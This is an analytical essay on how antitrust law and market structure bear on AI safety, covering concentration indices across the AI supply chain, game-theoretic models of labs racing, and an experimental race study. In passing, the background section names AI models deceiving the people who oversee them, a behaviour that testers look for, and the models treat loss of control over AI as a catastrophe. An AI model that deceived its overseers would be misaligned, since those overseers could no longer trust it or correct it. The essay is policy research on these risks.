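# Antitrust and Market Structure as Tools for AI Safety, Compared with Model Testing

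## Background: antitrust law, the AI industry and model testing

Antitrust law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, abuse of monopoly power, and mergers that harm competition. Outside the United States, it is usually called competition law. Legislators wrote it mainly to protect buyers from high prices and poor choice, without AI safety in mind. But it matters to AI safety because it is one of the few tools governments can use to change market structure, meaning how many firms compete, how large each one is, and who owns or supplies whom. The more familiar tool for AI safety is model testing, which means checking what a particular AI model can do and how it behaves.

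People who want safer AI disagree about which market structure would help. Some expect a less concentrated industry to race less and to spread power more widely. Racing here means developing AI faster, or with less safety work, than a company would choose if its rivals did not threaten to get ahead. Others expect more competitors to race harder, and think a regulator can hold three or four large firms to safety rules far more easily than thirty small ones. Both sides fear what Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes as a race to the bottom among frontier labs, the companies that develop AI models at or near the highest current capability. OpenAI warns in its charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions".

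Model testers look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and for dangerous conduct, such as deceiving the people who oversee the model. Developers do most of this testing, usually before release. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, independent non-profits and contractors also test models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them. Rivals occasionally test each other's models. In 2025, as Felstead recounts, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal evaluations on the other's models, but only on those already available to the public.

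### What antitrust law forbids

American antitrust law has three main prohibitions. One is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Because an agreement requires at least two parties, a lab that decides alone to delay a model does not violate section 1, but two labs that agree on the same delay might.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers the conduct of a single powerful firm. It forbids "monopolization", which Felstead, following a standard casebook, explains as the improper creation or maintenance of monopoly power. Because the power must be gained or kept improperly, a company that dominates because its product is better has not broken the law, however dominant it becomes, but one that keeps its position by, say, forcing customers into exclusive contracts may well have.

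Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 covers mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. The government can sue based on predicted harm, before any has happened. The section also applies to purchases of part of a company's stock, including minority stakes.

Read literally, section 1 would outlaw many ordinary business contracts, since nearly every contract restrains somebody. Courts therefore sort agreements between competitors into two main groups. Under the per se rule, some agreements are illegal whatever their purpose or effect. These typically include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, because judges have seen enough of them to presume the harm without measuring it in each case. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms based on the facts of the case. Two labs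 that agreed on what to charge for their models would face the per se rule, while an agreement to share a testing method would probably fall under the rule of reason.

The line between the per se rule and the rule of reason is not always clear. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to a plain restriction on output, because a sports league cannot exist unless the competing teams agree on some things. The NCAA still lost under the rule of reason. The choice of rule can decide a case, because under the per se rule defendants have little chance to argue that their agreement has benefits.

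The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission share civil enforcement of antitrust law, but only the Department of Justice can prosecute crimes. State attorneys-general and private parties can also sue. Felstead cites the Federal Trade Commission's observation that businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits. A company promised leniency by the federal agencies could therefore still be sued by states or private parties.

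European competition law is similar but lets the authorities do more on their own. The EU treaties prohibit restrictive agreements and the abuse of a dominant position, which can include charging unfair prices, something section 2 does not forbid. The European Commission investigates, decides and fines, and the courts review its decision afterwards, whereas the Department of Justice has to persuade a judge first. The Commission also exempts many joint research agreements in advance, within limits on the partners' market share. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can block a merger by its own decision, and it can review deals that give one firm only "material influence" over another. Both jurisdictions have added rules for the largest digital firms that apply before anyone proves harm. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on "gatekeepers", and the British authority can set conduct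 requirements for firms it designates as having "strategic market status".

### The layers of the industry

Supplying an AI product involves several markets, which writers usually picture as a stack of layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A firm is upstream of the firms it supplies and downstream of the firms it buys from.

The chip layer is itself a supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures and packages those chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Nvidia and AMD design processors to sell, while Google and Amazon design chips largely for their own data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud layer, which rents out computing power. Oracle, Alibaba and younger specialists such as CoreWeave are well behind. The model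 layer includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (which SpaceX gained by buying xAI), along with Mistral in France and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The top layer consists of applications, from coding tools such as Cursor to voice software from ElevenLabs.

The AI industry is less neat than the picture of a stack suggests. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used them to identify links between about 9,700 organisations. They found that the same firm often plays several roles and that some links are circular. For example, a company can invest in a customer that spends the money on the investor's own products. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most links, in that order. The data come from news articles, press releases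 and company blogs found by searching for model developers, so private deals are missing and well-publicised firms probably look more central than they are.

Entering the market for frontier AI models is expensive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure. A new competitor would not need to commit as much, but the figure helps explain why there are few frontier labs.

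### How concentrated is each layer?

Antitrust authorities mostly measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, or HHI. One takes each firm's share of the market in per cent, squares it, and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Suppose four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market. The squares of their shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, which add up to an HHI of 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.3. If the two smallest firms merge, their joint share of 30 per cent contributes 900 instead of 500, and the index rises to 3,400. A merger always adds twice the product of the two firms' shares. If a court instead splits the largest firm into equal halves, the index falls to 2,200.

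What counts as a high score is partly a matter of policy. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of concentration in blockchains, describes how American merger guidelines have changed the threshold for a highly concentrated market. It was 1,800 from 1982 until 2010, when it rose to 2,500, and the 2023 guidelines lowered it to 1,800 again. A high score is not itself illegal, but above the threshold the agencies presume that a merger that adds more than 100 points will harm competition.

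Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored the layers of the industry on this scale, with figures as of July 2026. The market for machines that make the most advanced chips scores 10,000, the maximum, because ASML has no competitor. Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory, scores 8,100, and high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174. Cloud computing scores 1,410, and the use of frontier models about 1,150. Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about AI monopolies focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry.

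Three companies hold most of the cloud market, but the cloud figure is lower than that might suggest because no single firm is very large and the rest of the market is scattered. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives Amazon 29 per cent of spending, Microsoft 20 and Google 13, and the squares of those shares add up to 1,410. For the third quarter of 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports 26 per cent for Amazon, 19 for Microsoft and 16 for Google, which brings the index down slightly to about 1,350, even with the smaller firms included.

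For models, the answer depends heavily on what one counts. The figure of 1,150 comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to whichever model they choose. The largest provider there had 19 per cent. But OpenRouter users tend to like switching between models, and hardly any ChatGPT users go through it. Akimitsu concedes that the figure is a snapshot of one platform. Counting the frontier models that each developer released in 2025 gives a lower score, around 490, which is what about twenty equal developers would produce. But that method gives a minor company's modest model the same weight as a leading lab's flagship.

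In the same dataset, model development is dispersed among firms but concentrated in two countries. Of 164 frontier models released in 2025, Chinese organisations made 79 and American ones 68. Those two shares alone give a concentration index of about 4,000. Akimitsu reports a country-level index of 5,539 for 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, though the 2026 value is provisional and covers only 23 models through July.

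Anthropic and OpenAI take 89 per cent of the revenue of AI start-ups, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. In August 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion. If the 89 per cent divides between them in that proportion, the index for start-ups is roughly 4,200. That figure somewhat overstates concentration, because it leaves out Google and Meta and because both labs pass a material part of their revenue on to cloud partners, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic, OpenAI Hold Majority Of Startup AI Revenue*. A survey of 100 executives at large companies also found a lopsided market, with OpenAI receiving about 56 per cent of their spending on models, The Decoder reports. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which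 conducted the survey, is an investor in OpenAI.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices for AI services, offers the most optimistic reading. It estimates that the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 for running language models on customers' behalf as competitors entered and prices dropped. It treats this as a market correcting itself, which makes antitrust intervention less urgent. The decline seems believable, but the level is more concerning, since 2,086 was moderate under the 2010 US merger guidelines and is high under those of 2023. The market shares used to calculate the index are also proxies, because transaction volumes are not public.

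Computing power is probably the most informative measure for safety, since it limits who can train the next frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading labs used at the end of 2025, in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Treating these five as the whole market gives an index of about 2,200. The error margins are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), and Chinese labs are not included. The result also depends heavily on how the market is defined. Epoch AI puts the world's operating AI computing power at about 16 million units. The five labs use under 40 per cent of that total, and on this basis their shares add little more than 300 points to the index.

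| What the shares count | Largest holders | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| High-bandwidth memory | top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | Akimitsu |
| Cloud spending, third quarter of 2026 | top three, 61% | about 1,350 | shares from Haranas |
| Running language models for customers, 2026 | not given | 2,086 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
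| Use of models on OpenRouter, July 2026 | top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | Akimitsu |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | not given | about 490 | Akimitsu |
| The same models, by country | China 48%, US 41% | about 4,000 | shares from Akimitsu |
| Computing power used by five labs, end of 2025 | OpenAI, 28% | about 2,200 | estimates from Epoch AI |

Even a well-chosen index does not measure market power directly. As Akimitsu acknowledges, economists have long warned that a firm may hold a large market share because it is better than its rivals, and that one has to know why concentration rose before deciding whether to worry.

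Akimitsu argues that antitrust authorities can do little about high scores in the most concentrated layers, since no merger review can create a second ASML or open a refinery in China, and that those layers require export controls and industrial policy instead. This is right about ASML but too strong as a general rule for chips, because Nvidia, which supplies about 86 per cent of AI processors, is an American company, and Felstead notes that the Department of Justice has investigated it.

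The White House does not see a concentration problem at the model layer. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of its National Economic Council, told an antitrust event that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now" and that the country was fortunate to have at least five frontier labs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Five is more than many industries have, but five equal firms sharing the whole market would score 2,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is above the government's threshold for a highly concentrated market. Baasch's better evidence was about the labs' conduct. He said that every week one lab's model overtakes another's on some benchmark. An antitrust official would see that as healthy competition, while people worried about an AI race would cite it as evidence of one.

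### Few rivals and shared owners

All the figures above describe horizontal concentration, or how few rivals share a single layer. The HHI does not measure vertical integration, in which one owner operates in several layers. If a cloud company with no models of its own bought a lab with no cloud business, every market share in both layers would stay the same, and so would the HHI for each layer.

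The frontier labs differ a good deal in how much computing hardware they or their parent companies own. Google DeepMind's parent company designs chips, runs a cloud and sells applications. Epoch AI estimates that it held more AI computing power than anyone else at the end of 2025, mostly thanks to its own chips. Meta's lab also belongs to a company with a very large stock of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, some of which are also their investors. Ownership of the hardware is becoming more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

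Horizontal concentration affects safety by changing how many labs fear being overtaken and how many a regulator has to watch. Vertical integration affects safety through control of inputs. The owner of a scarce input can deny it to downstream competitors, which economists call foreclosure, and a cloud company with its own lab has a motive to do this to other labs. If it succeeds, vertical integration leads to horizontal concentration. Integration can also lower prices. Two successive monopolies each add a margin to the price, but a single owner has no reason to add both, so it charges less and sells more. Consumers benefit, but the effect on safety is less clear because cheaper computing power also lets a lab move faster.

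Ownership also affects who could stop a dangerous project. A lab that rents its computers depends on an outside company, which could in principle refuse to supply a reckless training run, although it may be reluctant to do so if it has also invested in the lab. A lab inside an integrated group has no such outside supplier and answers only to its parent. If a court separated Google DeepMind from Google, there would still be five labs on Epoch's list, but one more of them would rent its computers from an outside company.

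## How the number of competing labs affects the speed of the race

Most arguments about the number of labs rest on game theory, because nobody can run an experiment that varies the number of frontier labs. A theorist writes down what each lab wants and what it can choose, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab can gain by changing only its own. The answers differ mainly because theorists disagree about what labs are rewarded for. Adding labs usually makes the race faster and more dangerous if the rewards go to whoever is first, but competition can make products safer if customers pay for reliability.

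### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model of such a race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability c between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, ranging from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster).

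If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, then cutting its safety level s by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the added risk balance when se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, and the chance of disaster is 1 − s. With μ and e both equal to 1, that chance is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Extra teams increase the danger because each team's own risk-taking is less likely to affect the outcome, while the reward for getting ahead stays the same.

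Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their rivals. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and it needs to be just fast enough to discourage the runner-up. It sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, so it is less careful when the runner-up is close behind. At the same values of μ and e, the risk is now 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. The risk rises with the number of teams because the best two of five tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own.

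The exception is that more teams can lower the risk if each team knows its own capability but no other team's. Only weak teams take chances then, and a winner that has beaten many others is rarely weak. With e at 0.5 and μ at 2, the formulas still show the risk rising, from 19 per cent for two teams to 44 per cent for five. With μ at 5, so that capability counts for much more than skimping on safety, the risk falls from 3 per cent for two teams to 1.3 per cent for five.

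Today's frontier labs publish benchmark scores with most of their releases, and according to Baasch, one of them overtakes another every week. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is close to the worst case, because capabilities are public and the leader's margin is tiny. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in an experimental race chose the unsafe option more often when they lagged, which fits this worry. But Armstrong and colleagues' model treats the whole race as a single decision, so a team cannot watch a rival and respond, finish a few months behind the winner, or earn money from customers along the way.

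### What a month of delay costs a lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race over time, through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Another 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a slower lab is better prepared for each new level of capability, but it also has a dangerous model for longer. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of better preparation outweighs the harm from longer exposure.

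The payoff of lab n is

Uₙ = e^(−H) × e^(−rTₙ) × (Πpₙ + B)

H is the total hazard that all the labs accumulate over the period, so e^(−H) is the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's payoff. Tₙ is the lab's arrival date in months, and r is a monthly discount rate, which makes later profits worth less. B is the value of the lab's own business if the world survives. Π is a commercial prize, which the lab wins with probability pₙ. Each month of head start over a rival multiplies the lab's odds of beating that rival by e^κ.

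Now let one of N equal labs consider arriving a month later. Call V the hazard that a month of delay removes along a lab's path of development. In Gan's main version each lab carries one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a delay by one lab lowers the total by V/N. In exchange the lab gives up r in discounting and κ(N−1)/N × Π/(Π+NB) in expected winnings. It accepts the delay only if the hazard it saves is at least as large as what it gives up. Multiplying through by N turns that condition into

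V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)Π/(Π+NB)

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. For a body that set one pace for all the labs, the hurdle would be just r, because delaying every lab equally saves all of V and does not change who wins the prize.

If r is 0.25 per cent a month, κ is 0.075 (so a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds by about 2.5) and Π = 3B, the hurdle is 5.0 per cent a month with two labs, 8.3 with three and 10.6 with four. With two labs, Nr contributes 0.5 per cent and the prize adds 0.075 × 1 × 3/5, or 4.5 per cent. With three, the parts are 0.75 and 7.5 per cent. A lab facing a higher hurdle turns down more chances to slow, and the resulting shares of computing power differ widely.

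| | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs under one common pace | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A fifth lab raises the hurdle again but changes nothing else, because the labs already put 95 per cent of their computing power into the race, which is all that remains after safety research.

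The row for three racing labs is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, and then chose κ so that three labs would do exactly that. The model's contribution is the difference between that row and the others, which is large but based on a scenario rather than data on real labs.

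Gan also runs the three-lab case with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle drops from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month, and the gap between racing and a common pace shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, because the common pace still carries a risk of 3.8 per cent. Labs race partly to win the prize and partly because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. When the effect of each motive is averaged over the order in which the two are removed, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the gap in the baseline and 44 per cent in the milder case. In a less dangerous world, a policy that shares out the prize would therefore close relatively less of the gap, and one that makes labs answer for the harm they cause would close relatively more.

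Gan's calibration fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, because discounting and the neglected harm would by themselves push labs past the assumed research share. Surveys of AI researchers put the median risk at 5 to 10 per cent, below this threshold. Gan replies that the risk from a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these estimates, which also cover slower and safer futures. That is reasonable, but it means the results are relevant mainly to people who already think a fast takeoff is very dangerous.

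### Does a new lab add danger or dilute it?

Gan's main version divides the hazard by the number of labs. If a fourth lab joins three others and all four work at the same pace, the industry's total hazard stays the same and each lab's share falls from a third to a quarter. Gan does this to isolate the effect of rivalry on incentives. It is an odd description of loss of control, since a new lab training a powerful model does not make the existing labs' models any safer.

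Gan therefore also fixes the hazard per lab at its level in a three-lab industry. The hurdle then no longer rises with every entrant. With the same values of r, κ and Π, it is 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, each may slow down as rivals arrive, because its chance of winning the prize shrinks relative to the business it already stands to lose. But more labs are producing hazard, and total risk still rises with each added lab, from one to five, in the calibrated cases. On this more realistic assumption, the case against extra labs depends less on each lab racing harder and more on the greater number of labs where something can go wrong.

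### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

In the same model, the race disappears if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then share one frontier, so a lab that does more research advances its rivals equally and cannot improve its odds of winning the prize. Its research also raises the danger at every lab, so it counts all of that danger when deciding how much research to do. The hurdle falls to r, and the labs choose the same pace a common rule would set. Removing the prize contest but keeping findings private would reduce research to 0.33 per cent of computing power, compared with 0.06 per cent under full publication.

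This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that openness made matters worse. A lab can use a rival's benchmark score only to see how close the rival is, but it can use a published method to catch up immediately.

Real releases fall short of Gan's ideal. A lab that publishes after six months has a six-month head start, which restores part of the race. Labs also keep some research private, which gives them a reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. The catastrophe in the model is loss of control, so the calculation omits the help that open publication might give to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

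One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a limit on all labs. If one of three labs cuts its research to the coordinated 0.06 per cent, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Near the point where all labs are level, rivals respond to one lab slowing slightly by slowing too only if Π/B is greater than N(N−2), and otherwise they speed up. This threshold is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five, so in a crowded industry a lab that slows slightly may lead its rivals to speed up unless the prize is very large.

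### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

In Gan's model, each extra lab adds a full set of computers. This fits a wealthy new entrant better than a break-up, because a court that splits a lab in two creates a rival but no new chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a case closer to a break-up. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of finishing first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI proves disastrous.

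When a fixed total of resources is spread over more firms, they shift resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This is the most direct theoretical argument against breaking up frontier labs, although it assumes that reaching AGI first is very valuable and that a break-up would not reduce that reward.

The model also has a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that size, they expect to gain from achieving it. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026, the public policy school where two of the three economists work). *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar result a "cancellation effect" and reports that it holds for any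 number of players. A lab's leaders could therefore sincerely warn about AGI and ask for regulation while continuing to build it.

The critical size also matters for policies that limit computing power. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer in a market with few firms, because firms spend some of them on precautions, but more dangerous in a crowded market. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Yet Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve matters, even though it adds a competitor, because private firms respond by becoming more cautious. The effect of an entrant in this model therefore depends partly on its goals. Firms respond in the same way to a rival's credible promise to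 slow down, which is a more hopeful result than Gan's.

### When customers reward safety

Customers play almost no part in these models of the race. In Gan's model, serving them uses computing power but adds nothing to a lab's payoff. But real labs earn most of their income by selling a product, and a buyer whose chatbot insults people or invents legal advice has reason to switch to another lab's product.

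*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training, which makes accidents rarer. The provider bears none of the damage, but it still has a reason to pay because it can charge more for a safer model.

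Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so it gains mostly at their expense. This effect grows with the number of agencies. If their products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), each agency's own benefit from cutting accident costs is 1.3 times the joint benefit with two agencies and 2.3 times with five. But each agency also sells less when it has more rivals, so its absolute benefit falls by about a third between two agencies and five, and safety spending falls with it. With many agencies the trend reverses, because the provider's own safety work helps all of them at once and its return rises with the number of customers. The provider may still spend too little, since its customers keep part of the gain.

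Tsoy varies the number of businesses that use AI, not the number of labs that build it, so its result does not contradict those of Gan or Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. A government could, without contradiction, want many competing businesses using AI and few labs building it. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and covers only errors that more training data can reduce.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) finds that the number of providers matters and that having more can help. It considers a user who asks several AI models for advice when each model's maker has its own aims. Suppose a doctor consults medical models from different drug companies, each of which wants its own drug prescribed. No single model is trustworthy, but the companies' biases differ and cancel out when averaged. Collina and colleagues prove that if some weighted combination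 of the providers' aims, with no negative weights, comes close to the user's own aims, competition for influence over the user can leave her about as well off as a perfectly aligned model would. One version of the result covers a user who tries all the models and then picks one.

They also tested how easily the condition holds. They had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, first with a prompt that stood in for a person's values and then with up to 100 reworded prompts that stood in for imperfect AI systems. The best weighted combination of the reworded prompts' judgments matched the original judgments much better than any single reworded prompt's did. They found the same with film ratings and answers to opinion polls. The condition becomes easier to meet as models become more varied, which is an argument for having more labs. The condition fails if all the labs share a bias, such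 as wanting users to spend as much time as possible with their products, because no weighting can cancel a shared bias. It also becomes harder to meet when users differ from one another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) gives an example in which providers that treat all users alike are of no use to them, and shows that providers that adapt to each user avoid the problem.

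Both models depend on the assumption that the person who chooses the AI is also the person it might harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties and are hard to trace to their source, so companies have less incentive to prevent them. A hospital will drop an AI that gets doses wrong, but it has much less reason to drop one that works well for the hospital and also helps a stranger design a pathogen. After a loss of control over AI, no customer can punish the lab responsible.

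Competition can also slow the race because companies learn from each other's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a product now or test it first. An early release reveals whether the product is safe. If the firms' technologies are similar and their tests are poor, each would like the other to go first, and one or both may hold back. The paper treats this delay as a loss because useful information arrives late, though someone worried about catastrophe might welcome the delay.

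Firms may still release products without waiting for the results of a good test. Suppose that two firms each have a product with a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, and that a test would show by the next period whether each product is safe. Suppose that liability for an unsafe release equals the profit from a safe one, and that a firm which releases first keeps 80 per cent of the market. Releasing now loses an average of 0.10 of one period's profit, so the firms would do better together by waiting. But if both products turn out to be safe, the early firm gains an extra 30 per cent of the market. When the products share the same flaws, both are safe with probability 0.45, so the head start is worth 0.135. This is more than the expected loss, so both firms release untested products. When the flaws are independent, both products are safe with probability 0.20 and the head start is worth only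 0.06, so a firm releases early only if it expects its rival to do the same.

Similar technology thus makes a race more likely when tests are good, and it undermines the benefit Collina and colleagues expect from competition. This matters for break-ups because a court that split a lab and gave both halves the same model would add a competitor without adding variety.

### Changing the number of labs, the prize, or neither

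Mergers, break-ups and publicly funded labs change the number of competing labs, but separating a lab from its cloud owner does not. In Gan's baseline, changing the number of labs affects the chance of catastrophe most when there are few of them. Going from three labs to two lowers that chance by 22 percentage points, while going from five to four does not lower it at all, because the labs race at maximum speed in both cases. The exact number of labs at which the race reaches maximum speed is an artefact of fitting the model to three labs, but the result suggests that a merger in a crowded field may improve safety little.

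Other policies change the prize, or how much a head start helps to win it. If κ is half as large, three racing labs take 29.4 months and the risk is 49 per cent, slightly lower than with two labs and the original κ. Choi and colleagues attribute the first-mover advantage partly to the data that early users supply and partly to the cost of switching, so a rule that let customers move easily between labs could slow a race. The "windfall clause" in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model by Armstrong and colleagues, would share the winner's gains. In that model's no-information formula, 1 − μ/(en), enmity (what a team loses by coming second) and the number of teams appear only as a product, so halving either one reduces the risk by the same amount. Antitrust law could have a similar effect without breaking up any lab, if labs believed that it would stop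 the winner from keeping a monopoly.

Some interventions change neither the number of labs (N) nor the prize (Π). In Gan's model, audits can lower risk without reducing what a lab gains by speeding up. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows that subsidies for computing power can raise or lower safety, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster with more computing power. Subsidising a lab that is much more careful than its rivals often helps, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can do harm. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines the possibility that two firms could pause together without any outside rule. A binding limit on research speed also leaves N and Π unchanged, and in Gan's calibration it lowers risk to 6 per cent, a much larger reduction than removing a lab or halving κ achieves.

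## What experiments and the labs' own conduct show about rivalry and safety

In models of the AI race, labs work out what they stand to gain and act on it, but the people who run real labs may not. Two studies from 2026 put players into an artificial race and recorded their choices. Real labs have also published policies on how they would respond to their rivals' actions.

### People in an artificial race

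For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each person ran one of two companies in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved their company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 units if both chose Unsafe. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

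After the race, the winner, or both players if they tied, might lose everything they had earned in it. The loser faced no such risk. The chance of losing the earnings was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk that Domingos and Han set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent for different groups.

The prize is large compared with the earnings from each round, so even a tiny lead is valuable. If a race lasts the expected nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, each earns 9 units plus half the prize, or 59 in total. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright and can expect about 103 units if the maximum risk is 60 per cent, or 99 if it is 90 per cent. The incentive resembles the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities, where the leader takes just enough risk to stay in front.

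People chose Unsafe more than half the time at every level of risk. After the first round, they chose it on average 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 than at 60, and that people's appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 per cent group later, and its difference from the other two is small but statistically significant.

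The finding in the study's title comes from exploratory analysis of the same data and is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. Unsafe choices also create leads, so the players in front are often those who were already taking risks.

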